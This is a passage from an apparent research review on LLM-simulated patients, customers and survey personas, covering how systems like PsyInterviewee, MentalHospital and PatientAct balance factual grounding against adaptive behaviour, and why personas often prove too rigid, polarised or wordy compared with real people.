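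Requiring the profile to support every clinical claim is stricter than checking for contradictions. If the profile contains no information about medication, "I have never taken medication" doesn't contradict it but still counts as an error.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues illustrate vulnerability with a patient who has had a low mood for about five months and has seen less of other people for about six. When asked neutrally how long the low mood has lasted, the patient might correctly say five months. Another interviewer confuses the two durations and asks, "During these six months of low mood, what has changed?" If the patient accepts this and later uses the six months to explain how the illness began, the interviewer's mistake becomes part of the medical history. In the profile, the patient withdrew from people about a month before the low mood began, but in the altered history both began together,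 so a trainee could draw the wrong conclusion about which led to the other.

From then on the patient may say "six months" every time. Comparing those answers with earlier replies would reveal no problem, just as it revealed none with Deborah's borrowed life in Duluth.

The same profile, in which the patient has little energy and finds work more of an effort, also illustrates rigidity. Suppose one interviewer asks neutrally about daily life, another demands details, and a third respects the patient's reluctance and gently asks about work. A patient who tells all three "I have little energy" is truthful every time but gives a trainee nothing to learn from. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues add that one repeated answer isn't enough to establish rigidity, because the question may have only one correct answer.

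Those examples are invented, but the paper also includes real output. One simulator, adapted from an earlier system called TalkDep, gave a neutral and a supportive interviewer identical replies. Patient-Ψ, a 2024 system for training therapists, did vary its replies. Its profiles are built around a patient's beliefs and ways of coping. Playing a woman who had been attacked on her way home, it described the attack to a neutral interviewer but told a pushy one only about being constantly on edge. With a supportive interviewer, it added that the woman has someone stay on the phone until she gets home. In the profile, she only checks her emergency contacts before going out.

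### Keeping the interviewer's words out of the facts

PsyInterviewee is designed to prevent both failures by handling facts and behaviour in separate channels. The truth channel treats the profile as read-only. For each question, it checks whether the profile supports, rules out, partly supports or omits what the interviewer asks about, and this limits what the reply may state. The interaction channel assesses the interviewer's manner and adjusts two numbers, openness $o$ and defensiveness $d$. These can change how the patient behaves, but shouldn't change facts such as how long the illness has lasted. After the model writes a reply, an audit compares its clinical claims with the profile and can require another attempt.

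Openness starts at 0.35 and defensiveness at 0.20. At each turn, a language model rates the interviewer's empathy $e$ and pressure $p$, and these ratings determine a target for each number. Apart from an extra term for respecting the patient's boundaries, the targets are

$$o^{*} = 0.35 + 0.32e - 0.45p, \qquad d^{*} = 0.20 + 0.58p - 0.18e$$

with both kept between 0.05 and 0.85. The patient then moves a fifth of the way towards each target:

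$$o_t = 0.8\,o_{t-1} + 0.2\,o^{*}, \qquad d_t = 0.8\,d_{t-1} + 0.2\,d^{*}$$

Suppose an interviewer's questions are rated 1 for pressure and 0 for empathy. After one such question, the patient's openness falls from 0.35 to 0.29 and defensiveness rises from 0.20 to 0.32. After five in a row, openness is 0.15 and defensiveness is 0.59. The simulated patient reacts mildly to a single rude question but becomes much more guarded if the rudeness continues.

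Designers have found other ways to handle questions that the profile doesn't answer. SAPS, a patient simulator from 2024, has a rule to deny anything the profile doesn't mention when the question is specific, so a trainee who asks about past medication may hear "none" when the record just doesn't mention any. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores what the patient has told the clinician, including details that were never in the profile. The system is unfinished and has no published results yet.

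Such a memory makes sense for everyday details that the profile lacks, like a sister's job or the name of a street. It is riskier for symptoms, because it could preserve a mistake such as the six months. PsyInterviewee's audit makes a similar distinction and never blocks a reply for a harmless, non-clinical inaccuracy.

### Consistent across turns, wrong about the patient

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues compared PsyInterviewee with four other simulators on 30 patient profiles. All the simulators ran on Qwen3.7-Plus. The same automated counsellor, which couldn't see the profiles, interviewed each patient for 25 turns. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored the interviews from 1 to 5. The grounding score measures whether the profile supports the patient's clinical claims, and the score for consistency across turns measures whether those claims agree with each other.

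| Simulator | Grounding (Qwen judge) | Grounding (DeepSeek judge) | Consistency across turns (Qwen judge) | Consistency across turns (DeepSeek judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | 1.27 | 1.01 | 4.97 | 4.90 |
| PSYCHE | 1.30 | 1.00 | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| SAPS | 1.71 | 1.37 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Adapted from TalkDep | 2.69 | 1.12 | 4.87 | 4.97 |
| PsyInterviewee | 3.68 | 2.31 | 4.53 | 4.60 |

Patient-Ψ almost never contradicted itself, but its grounding score was close to the lowest possible. PSYCHE, a simulator with detailed psychiatric histories, got a perfect consistency score and the lowest possible grounding score from the DeepSeek judge. Anyone who tested only for contradictions between turns would have chosen one of these two over PsyInterviewee.

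The low grounding scores look worse than they are, because the scale is severe. A reply with a minor error costs 0.8 points, one with a material error 1.8 and one with a severe error 3.0. Each faulty reply after the first costs another 0.2. A patient who makes two material errors in 25 replies therefore scores

$$5 - (1.8 + 1.8 + 0.2) = 1.2$$

Four minor errors give the same result. For the patient with two bad replies, Abdulhai and colleagues' prompt-to-line score, which is the share of acceptable lines, would be 23 out of 25, or 0.92. The same interview can score near the top of one scale and near the bottom of the other. Patient-Ψ's 1.27 means that a typical interview contained at least a few errors, not that most of what the patient said was false. That scale also can't go below 1, so it hardly distinguishes a patient with three material errors from one with fifteen.

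PsyInterviewee is built on Patient-Ψ, so the difference between them comes largely from the added controls. These controls clearly help with grounding, but the DeepSeek judge's score of 2.31 means errors still get past the audit fairly often. PsyInterviewee was also slightly less consistent across turns than Patient-Ψ.

To test adaptation, the researchers split each conversation into three matched branches after two or four opening replies. The interviewer was neutral in one branch, pressuring in another and supportive in the third, but pursued the same clinical topics in all three. Each branch had eight more replies. Partway through, the pressuring interviewer apologised, which gave the patient a reason to relax again. The last two questions were identical in all three branches, so any remaining difference in behaviour could reflect how the interviewer had treated the patient earlier.

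PsyInterviewee had the best average score for adaptation under both judges, but two of the four measures are based only on the length of replies. One gives full marks if replies are at least 20% longer with the supportive interviewer than with the neutral one, and at least 20% longer with the neutral one than with the pressuring one. The other checks that replies aren't much longer than people's typical answers in screening interviews. Length is a crude sign of disclosure, since a patient can talk at length without revealing much, and some people talk more when they feel attacked.

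The other two measures cover how the patient handles boundaries and whether earlier treatment affects later behaviour. Averaged over these two, PsyInterviewee scored 3.72 with the Qwen judge, just behind Patient-Ψ's 3.75. With the DeepSeek judge, it scored 3.53, behind PSYCHE's 3.72. The experiment therefore shows that PsyInterviewee's patients say less under pressure, but not that they manage boundaries better than simpler simulators.

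### Do repairs to facts and behaviour interfere?

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also ablated each channel. Without the truth channel, grounding fell from 3.57 to 1.55, while consistency across turns barely changed, from 4.67 to 4.60. The simulated patient evidently went back to inventing details and keeping to them. Without the interaction channel, the score for adapting reply length fell from 4.00 to 2.53. The score for boundaries fell only from 3.70 to 3.53, and the score for the influence of earlier treatment rose from 3.87 to 3.97.

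So each channel improves what it was built to improve. But these results don't establish that the channels work independently, because the researchers tested the patient without the truth channel only on facts and the patient without the interaction channel only on behaviour. Neither the main text nor the appendices give the missing scores.

Side effects are quite possible. A simulated patient whose every clinical claim has to pass an audit may say less to a sympathetic interviewer than it should, while one that opens up makes more claims and so has more chances to get one wrong. Checking for these effects would require running both tests on four versions of the patient: one with both channels, one with each channel alone, and one with neither.

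No mental-health experts reviewed the judges' scores. Most of the profiles were adapted from a synthetic dataset of Chinese psychiatric conversations, and experts hadn't validated the adapted versions.

In *MentalHospital*, a simulated clinic for testing AI doctors, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to the four-version design. Its patients are based on 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records and have two components, which the paper calls skills. The presentation skill describes how the patient looks, speaks and relates to others. The memory skill stores the patient's experiences by topic and retrieves one when the doctor asks about it.

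The researchers asked 12 questions to all four versions of each of 20 patients. Some questions were open, some were about specific facts, and some contained a false assumption, like the question about six months of low mood. A panel of language models checked the facts. Three clinicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated how realistic the patients were from 1 to 5.

| Version | Expected facts disclosed (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Realism |
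|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 72.4 | 7.8 | 2.12 |
| Presentation only | 72.4 | 9.0 | 4.12 |
| Memory only | 84.8 | 4.5 | 3.55 |
| Both skills | 88.9 | 3.1 | 4.17 |

The presentation skill nearly doubled the realism score but did not change the share of facts disclosed. Hallucinations, meaning claims that the record doesn't support, rose slightly, by about three of the 240 replies, which could be chance. A simulated patient can therefore become much more convincing without becoming more accurate, so the facts still need checking even when the patient makes a good impression on a clinician.

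The memory skill improved the handling of the facts and also raised realism from 2.12 to 3.55. (The paper's table shows a drop of 0.57 beside the 3.55, but it refers to the presentation-only version in the row above.) Improving only the patient's manner did little for the facts. Realism probably rose with the memory skill because a patient who recalls one experience at a time no longer sounds like someone reading out a medical record. Yang, Sun and colleagues describe the replies of the version without skills as too explicit and like a summary.

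The questions were the same for every version and the interviewer's attitude never varied, so realism here covers how the patient comes across but not whether the patient adapts. The published scores also combine the three kinds of question, so they don't show how often the patient accepted a false assumption.

### Resistance, and who judges it

A single level of openness can't represent a patient who talks freely about poor sleep but avoids mentioning childhood. Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *PATIENTACT* by giving each item in the client's memory its own trust threshold. Trust runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. After each exchange, it can rise or fall slightly (by 0.25) or significantly (by 0.5), depending on how the therapist behaved and on the client's character. A memory with a threshold of 3.5 would become available after two significant gains or four slight ones.

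If the therapist asks about a sensitive subject too early, the system withholds the memory and notes that the subject makes the client uncomfortable. It then chooses an emotional reaction and a behaviour before writing the reply. One possible behaviour is resistance, which can take seven forms, including very short answers, a change of subject, hostility, and agreement without real engagement.

Sabour, Ng and colleagues compared PatientAct with three other simulators, including Patient-Ψ and the method that Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues developed for motivational interviewing. All four used GPT-4o. Ten people with a background in psychology rated 80 of the conversations without knowing which system had produced them, and each conversation had three raters. PatientAct scored 3.82 out of 5 for the quality of the client's resistance, and no other system scored above 3.15. In one case, Patient-Ψ's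 client was already talking about "walking on eggshells" around her partner by the fourth turn and soon proposed her own solutions. PatientAct's client twice asked to talk about something else before she began to explore the problem.

The raters found the motivational-interviewing method the least realistic of the four, at 2.83. In the same case, its client ran out of things to say and spent the last turns saying thank you and goodbye. The test may have been unfair, because the method was designed for clients with a habit to change, while these clients had depression or anxiety.

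The paper concludes that a good profile improves realism more than mechanisms for changing behaviour do, partly because Patient-Ψ came second on most measures with a fixed prompt. Its ablation suggests otherwise, because putting PatientAct's whole detailed profile in the prompt lowered realism from 4.15 to 3.27, below Patient-Ψ's 3.52. The detailed profile seems to have helped only when something controlled which parts of it the client could use.

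The ablation also revealed a problem with automatic scoring. GPT-5.4 rated the same systems under the same guidelines as the human raters.

| Version of PatientAct | Disclosure pace: people | Disclosure pace: LLM judge | Resistance: people | Resistance: LLM judge | Realism: people | Realism: LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.82 | 3.25 | 4.15 | 3.85 |
| No trust thresholds | 3.22 | 4.33 | 2.88 | 2.95 | 3.32 | 3.67 |
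| Whole profile in the prompt | 3.40 | 4.38 | 2.78 | 2.67 | 3.27 | 3.73 |
| No choice of reaction and behaviour | 3.75 | 4.75 | 2.98 | 3.45 | 3.55 | 3.92 |

People preferred the full system on these measures and on the two others in the study. The LLM judge rated the version in the last row higher on all five, so a developer who relied on it would have removed a component that people thought made the client considerably better. Removing the trust thresholds also lowered the judge's score for the pace of disclosure by only 0.09, while the human score fell by 0.93.

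Across the five measures, the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's ranged from 0.09 to 0.37. The human raters agreed with each other only moderately, which limits how closely any judge could match them, but these correlations are still very low. Sabour, Ng and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may favour text in the default style of GPT-4o, a model from the same family. That would explain why it favoured the version with the least control over how the client reacts.

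Coherence, on which PatientAct scored 4.37, measures whether the client seems like the same person throughout. Neither the people nor the judge compared what the clients said with their profiles, so the study provides evidence about behaviour but not about profile consistency.

The disagreement between people and the LLM judge is also a reason to trust some of PsyInterviewee's scores less than others. LLM judges can probably check facts reasonably well, since Abdulhai and colleagues' much older judge mostly agreed with people on whether a line fitted the profile. PsyInterviewee's scores for boundaries and for the influence of earlier treatment are less certain, because they depend on the kind of judgement that GPT-5.4 made so differently from people. As a precaution, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues have their judges only collect quoted evidence from the conversation, which a program then turns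 into a score. This may work better than asking a model for a rating, but they haven't compared the results with clinicians' ratings.

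## When more consistency makes a persona less like a real person

Real people's behaviour changes with the situation, and people who share a trait still differ from one another. A simulated patient can be faithful to the case record but so rigid that it treats a kind interviewer and a rude one alike. Simulated customers and survey respondents can have the same fault, which is easy to mistake for a strength because a persona that shows its traits strongly in every situation does well on many consistency tests.

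### How people vary and stay themselves

Much of the evidence on within-person variation comes from studies in which people report several times a day how they have just been behaving. The psychologist William Fleeson concluded from such reports in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of states, where a state is how talkative, anxious or careful someone is at a given moment. An extravert is sometimes quieter than an introvert, but is more talkative on average. *How Stable, Really?* summarises later studies by Fleeson and Gallagher, in which people's trait scores generally predicted their overall level of the matching behaviour, but individuals varied more over time than they differed from each other.

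Walter Mischel, the critic of personality questionnaires, and Yuichi Shoda argued that this variation follows stable **if–then patterns** that are part of a personality: if a situation has a certain feature, the person tends to react in a certain way. With Jack Wright, they observed children at a summer camp. Some children tended to become aggressive when other children teased them, others when an adult warned them, and these patterns recurred over the summer. *The shape of emotion regulation* (Blanke et al., 2020) gives the milder example of one person who is talkative with friends but not with strangers, and another who is talkative with both.

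Suppose two retired nurses, Ruth and Joan, both have "careful with money" in their profiles. The table gives invented scores, from 1 to 7, for how carefully each spends.

| | Buying an appliance | Presents for grandchildren | Dinner with friends | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Joan | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

If Ruth spoils her grandchildren every Christmas, that is as characteristic of her as her caution over the appliance. A persona that scored 5 in all three situations would fit the profile and have the right average, but would not behave like either woman.

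Researchers often summarise such data with the **between-person share**, the fraction of total variation that comes from stable differences between people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites shares of 0.18 to 0.33 for momentary Big Five states, so most of the variation was within people. The share depends on the measure and the sample. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.55 for daily behaviours and from 0.54 to 0.67 for experiences such as feelings.

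### A claimed limit on fixed profiles

In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng argue that a persona with a fixed profile cannot reproduce this kind of variation. They split behaviour into a part that belongs to the person, a part that belongs to the situation, and a part that belongs to the combination. If $Y_{p,c}$ is the behaviour of person *p* in situation *c*, the combined part is what remains after removing both averages:

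$$R_{p,c} = Y_{p,c} - \bar{Y}_{p} - \bar{Y}_{c} + \bar{Y}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_p$ is the person's average, $\bar{Y}_c$ is the situation's average and $\bar{Y}$ is the overall average. For Ruth's presents, the remainder is 2 − 5 − 4 + 5 = −2, and for Joan's it is +2. In real data, the remainder also contains noise.

Some of the remainder is predictable from the type of person. Harry and Feng describe types by **identity states**, such as parent, employee or friend, which a situation can bring out and which come with their own norms. They therefore split the remainder again:

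$$R_{p,c} = m(\lambda_p, c) + \Delta_{p,c}$$

The term $\lambda_p$ describes how strongly the person belongs to each type, and *m* is the typical reaction of such people to the situation. If devoted grandmothers generally overspend on presents, that tendency is part of *m*, and $\Delta$ includes only what is specific to Ruth.

Their proposed criterion compares a simulated population with a real one in three respects: the between-person share, the amount of variation in *R*, and the correlation between the simulated *R* and the real person's $\Delta$. The claimed limit concerns the correlation. A persona's output depends only on its profile $\pi_p$, the situation $X_c$ and random variation $\eta$, so its remainder has the form

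$$R^{\text{sim}}_{p,c} = g(\pi_p, X_c) + \eta_{p,c}$$

for some function *g*. The proof then makes two main assumptions:

- **About the profile:** for someone whose type and demographics we already know, the profile contains no further information about $\Delta$.
- **About the situation:** for the same person, the situation in which we observe them contains no further information about $\Delta$ either.

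Some technical conditions are also necessary, such as the profile's writer not choosing its content with the test situations in mind. The covariance between the simulated remainder and $\Delta$ is then exactly zero, however large the model is.

### Does the proof hold up?

A model given a profile and a situation can respond differently for each person. A thrifty persona and a spendthrift will react differently to the same discount without any update to their profiles. The proof allows for this, because *g* can be any function of the two inputs. The limit is on how closely the persona's variation can match that of one particular person. Ruth and Joan have the same profile, so the model can't determine which of them spoils her grandchildren, just as it couldn't distinguish the two Maras.

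The proof therefore depends mainly on its assumption about the profile. If a profile contains nothing about Ruth's peculiarities, no model can reproduce them except by luck. But if someone adds "spends freely on her grandchildren", the assumption fails, even though the profile is still a fixed text. If–then patterns like this are easy to write down. Harry and Feng acknowledge that a profile based on someone's behaviour in several situations would break the assumption, yet they also write that richer personas cannot correct the distortion. That claim goes further than the proof, which shows that a bigger model can't make up for information missing from the profile. The proof doesn't show that a fixed profile can't contain that information.

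They also give a bound for profiles and situations that reveal a little about $\Delta$:

$$|\text{Cov}| \le 4M^2\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{2}}$$

*M* is the largest possible size of either quantity, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ measure how much information the profile and the situation reveal. The covariance can never exceed $M^2$ anyway, so the bound stops being useful once $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ reaches 1/8 nat, or about 0.18 bits. The answer to a single yes-or-no question can contain a whole bit, so the bound may rule out nothing for a profile based on a two-hour interview.

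Harry and Feng's alternative, the **person-in-context** design, has the same limit. It stores a fixed set of identity states for each person, and a rule selects one to suit the situation. The rule uses only stored information and the situation, so the output depends on the same kinds of input as before. Selecting a type also can't recover $\Delta$, which is by definition what the types leave unexplained. The design could still help in other ways, for instance by telling the model that a devoted grandmother is now shopping for her grandchildren.

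### Reddit users and recruitment adverts

Harry and Feng tested the designs on 1,667 Reddit users, each with three posts in different subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). A text-analysis program had scored the posts on the Big Five and 21 other dimensions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then simulated each user three ways: with a profile based on those 21 dimensions, with the same profile plus the subreddit's name, and with an identity state selected for that user and subreddit. The figures below are averages over the Big Five.

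| | Real users | Profile only | Profile and subreddit | Selected identity state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between-person share | 0.013 | 0.909 | 0.799 | 0.285 |
| Correlation with the person-specific part | – | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

The gap in the first row is very large, but the two sets of scores were measured differently. The real users' scores come from a program that analyses the words in short posts, and any noise in those scores counts as within-person variation. The simulated scores are ratings the model gave after brief reasoning. The real users' between-person share of 1% is also far below the 18% to 55% in the studies of behaviour above, so it probably makes people look more changeable than they are. The profile-only version had little chance to vary, because nothing told the model which subreddit it was in. The version that named the subreddit is the fairer comparison, and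 its 80% is still well above any human figure for behaviour.

The selected identity states came closest on every trait, but their average of 0.285 makes the match look better than it was, because a negative value for neuroticism lowers it. That value was −0.25, which means that scores from the same user differed from each other more than they would by chance. For extraversion the match was almost exact, at 0.023 against 0.019. For agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, the shares were between 0.49 and 0.59.

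None of the designs captured much of what was specific to a person. The test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, so it can't rank the three designs. Noise in the posts would keep even a perfect simulator's correlation well below 1. The result is consistent with the proof, but also with these scores containing almost no person-specific signal.

The other test used a published survey, led by Harry, of 829 Black adults in the United States. Each rated one of four adverts for a clinical trial. The advert about managing blood pressure did worse, relative to one about contributing to science, among people with high or low trust in the healthcare system than among those in between. All six coefficients for this pattern were negative, but only three were statistically significant.

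With 6,632 simulated respondents, the fixed profiles reproduced five of the six directions. When Harry and Feng added one neutral sentence naming the advert's theme, the score fell to zero, below the average of three expected from guessing. The fixed profiles also dropped to two or three when the baseline was all the other adverts instead of the one about science. A match that depends on one sentence, or on the choice of baseline, is weak evidence that the personas react as the respondents did.

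The person-in-context design matched two of the six directions. It reproduced the general effect of trust, as the average appeal of the adverts rose from 2.41 among distrustful personas to 3.42 among trusting ones. But Harry and Feng had largely built this effect in, because they had set the base rate of a "medical sceptic" state by hand, at 70% for distrustful personas and 15% for trusting ones. It is difficult to know when a real person would be in that state, but the model acted it out convincingly once it was active. Among 479 personas that happened to respond both with and without it, the sceptical state lowered appeal by 1.76 points on a five-point scale.

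### Personas that are too far apart

A simulated population can also be unrealistic as a group when every member matches its profile. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the makers of SimulateBench) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes (2026). The models answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as these personas, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

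They measured **persona fidelity** by the rank correlation ρ between a persona's assigned level of a trait (low, neutral or high) and its score. To measure how far apart the groups were, they used Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the average scores of high-trait and low-trait personas, and *s* is the standard deviation within the groups. Three further measures treat each set of 44 answers as a point in space:

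- **Coverage** is the share of real people who have at least one persona in their neighbourhood. The neighbourhood extends to one of the person's nearest human neighbours.
- **Clustering**, measured by the Hopkins statistic, is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 when they form tight clumps.
- **Complexity** estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in.

| | Fidelity (ρ) | Separation (*d*) | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
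|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | – | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 13.7 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| HER-32B | 0.93 | 11.0 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 7.8 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 separated its high-trait and low-trait personas by more than six standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between groups of people, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations, and note that psychologists already call a difference of 2 "huge".

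That comparison is too harsh, because those human groups were not selected for high or low trait scores. In a normally distributed population divided into thirds by trait score, the top and bottom thirds differ by a *d* of about 4.1. A large *d* is also partly a consequence of high fidelity. Even when three equal groups are in perfect order with no overlap, ρ reaches only about 0.94, so a model that scores above 0.9 has to keep the groups almost completely separate. But values from 7.7 to 13.7 are far too high even compared with the fairer figure of 4.1.

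Such values can come from exaggerated differences between groups or from a lack of differences within them. Averages on a five-point scale can't be more than four points apart, so a *d* of 13.7 requires a standard deviation within the groups of no more than 0.3 points. The highly conscientious personas, for example, must have had nearly the same conscientiousness scores, whatever their ages, jobs and histories.

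Lower fidelity does not by itself make personas more like real people. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, had a separation of only 1.1, and its personas were evenly scattered and varied in many directions. Without the coverage score, it would look like the best model in the table, but its personas reached the neighbourhoods of only 6% of real people. They used the five answer options almost equally often, roughly as random answers would. Real people's answers vary in related ways; for example, someone who gets nervous easily usually also worries a lot.

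Increasing the simulated population from 50 to 1,100 personas improved coverage and complexity only slightly. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to role-play literary characters, had lower coverage than the original (0.16 compared with 0.47) and chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers.

Some of the mismatch may arise because the invented personas were not sampled to resemble the American respondents. But when Qwen3-32B received profiles of the 2,058 real participants instead, its answers still formed separate clusters, while the human answers were spread out. The results also depend on the task, since CoSER-Llama-8B was the most uniform model on personality but the most varied on 131 moral dilemmas. Xiao and colleagues tested no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the size of the problem in the strongest current models is unknown.

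Shopping preferences show a similar loss of variety. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compares real Amazon reviewers with personas based on their histories. The personas ranked items correctly 72% to 85% of the time, but members of the same group were much more alike among the personas (similarity of 0.94 to 0.99) than among the real users (0.56 to 0.68). A shop that used the personas to plan its product range would underestimate how much its customers' tastes differ.

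### Instructions taken too far

Personas can also exaggerate how a person talks. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps simulated customers with flights or shop orders. Some of the simulated customers have instructions about their mood. When each model was told it was extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just said it was really upset. The paper calls this exaggeration **directive amplification**.

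The effect varied greatly between models. The behavioural instructions raised GPT-5-mini's average message length from 514 to 1,218 characters and its rate of frustration words from 2.1% to 16.7%. GPT-4o's rate of frustration words rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. The same customer persona can therefore be a much harder test with one simulator than with another.

When Zhu and colleagues removed the instructions, the agent's average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4% in the shop tasks but barely changed in the airline tasks. Some of the difference in the shop tasks may be legitimate, since an angry customer is harder to help.

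They address this by showing the model how a real person writes. They extracted profiles from thousands of real conversations with a chatbot, pairing each instruction with quotations from the user. For instance, an instruction to use filler words comes with sentences in which that user wrote "hmm". The quotations show the model how much hesitation to imitate.

To test this, a simulated user brought the same problem to a chatbot as a real user had, and an LLM judge compared the two conversations on five aspects. With the profiles, the share of matches rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched in 93% of cases with or without a profile, which raises both figures. On the other four aspects, the average rose from about 7% to 33%, so about two thirds of those comparisons still failed.

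The true improvement could be smaller. For a quarter of the test conversations, the user had no other conversation on record, so the instructions came from the same conversation the persona was supposed to match. Zhu and colleagues removed the quotations in these cases but kept the instructions. They also did not directly compare profiles with and without quotations. Writing style matched less often in travel than in business, and more travel users had lost all their quotations, but the two fields could differ for other reasons.

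A profile that is accurate on average can also make a persona overshoot in a particular conversation. In conversations about technology, matches on technical knowledge fell from 99% without a profile to 89% with one. Because of within-person variation, a profile that combines all of a user's conversations may call for the user's usual level of technical vocabulary when a conversation needed less.

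### Which statements make personas polarised

Some exaggeration begins when researchers turn survey answers into a profile. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, who had rated parties, politicians and organisations from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the profiles, a rating of 90 or more became "You love", and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate". The profiles also stated each respondent's party, vote, demographics, ideology and interests.

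The researchers then removed first the statements about loves and hates, then the party, then the vote. All versions kept the person's ideology and the issues they considered most important. Each version answered questions about both parties and took part in a simulated social network resembling Twitter.

| Measure | Full profile | Without loves and hates | Party also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between warmth towards own party and the other | About 15 points larger than in the survey | Matches the survey | Smaller than in the survey |
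| Good traits for own party, bad traits for the other | Almost universal | Almost unchanged | Clearly weaker |
| Preference for following members of own party | As strong as possible | Unchanged | Weaker |
| Links between parties in the network | Almost none | Almost unchanged | Many more |

Each kind of statement mostly affected the measure closest to it. The loves and hates came from warmth ratings, so they influenced warmth ratings. The statement of party membership influenced how personas judged and followed other people. Removing the same statements only from the short public biographies that personas saw of each other had little effect on the network, so the polarisation came mainly from the personas' own instructions.

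Every statement the researchers removed matched the respondent's survey answers, yet the less complete profiles produced behaviour closer to that of real people on some measures. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that salience explains this. A survey records someone's party however rarely they think about it, but in a prompt the party becomes an instruction that applies to every post. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to the profiles left the personas just as politically polarised.

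No version matched all the human benchmarks. With all three kinds of statement removed, 46.0% of Democratic personas and 22.4% of Republican ones said they would follow someone from the other party. In one study of Twitter, 33% of liberal users and 20% of conservative users followed politicians or users on the other side. These personas' warmth ratings were also less polarised than those in the survey. The Twitter data come from legislators and people who follow politicians, and neither group is typical of Twitter users. These results can show how sensitive a simulation is to its profiles, but not which profile is correct. A researcher who tried versions until one matched a single benchmark would probably get the other measures wrong.

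### Comparing personas with real users

The most direct check is to have people do the same tasks as the simulators. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators that dealt with the same agent.

The simulators were generally wordier and more polite than the people and gave more information at once. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of the people's, and 49.0% of GPT-4o's were polite, compared with 15.3% of the people's. Most of the general-purpose simulators also made the agent look better than it was. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers and with up to 77.8% of the simulated ones.

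For each habit, such as politeness, Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

A simulator scores 67 if it is polite either twice as often or half as often as people. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness. The researchers combined such scores with measures of task success and of how the simulators rated the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0 on the resulting index. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, so even the best simulator differs from people much more than groups of people normally differ from each other.

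Telling a simulator what it does wrong may not make it more like a real person overall. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits moved closer to the human ones, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. One small trial doesn't prove that prompting can't work, but it fits the results of *RealUserSim*, in which written instructions often pushed a persona past the target.

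The human customers were also role-playing, with someone else's booking and no money at stake. People who have really missed a flight may be less patient than either group.

Bao and colleagues' EVAL4SIM applies the same two-sided idea to conversations between personas. It compares them with PersonaChat, a collection of chats between people who were each given a short profile. EVAL4SIM first measures how easily a search program can pick out the right conversation from a speaker's profile. The score is 1 if the right conversation ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on. With 1,000 wrong conversations in the pool, the human chats average about 0.3. A simulated speaker who mentions teaching in every other line would be easier to find than a real teacher, which would lower its final score.

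For writing style, another program judges whether two pieces of text come from the same speaker. The final score depends on the distance from the human result:

$$\text{human similarity} = 1 - \frac{|\text{simulated} - \text{human}|}{\text{human}}$$

If people scored 0.60, scores of 0.54 and 0.66 would both give a similarity of 0.90. Qwen3 1.7B's speakers were easier to tell apart than the human ones, so they received 0.919 instead of full marks. EVAL4SIM scores the flow of the conversation in the same way, and its measure of flow includes how often speakers contradict their profiles or themselves, so personas can in principle lose marks for contradicting themselves less often than people do.

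No simulator was closest to people on every measure. Qwen3 14B had the most human-like consistency of style among the ten sets of conversations but came ninth for flow. Qwen3 30B had the best overall score, 0.951, although it came sixth for style.

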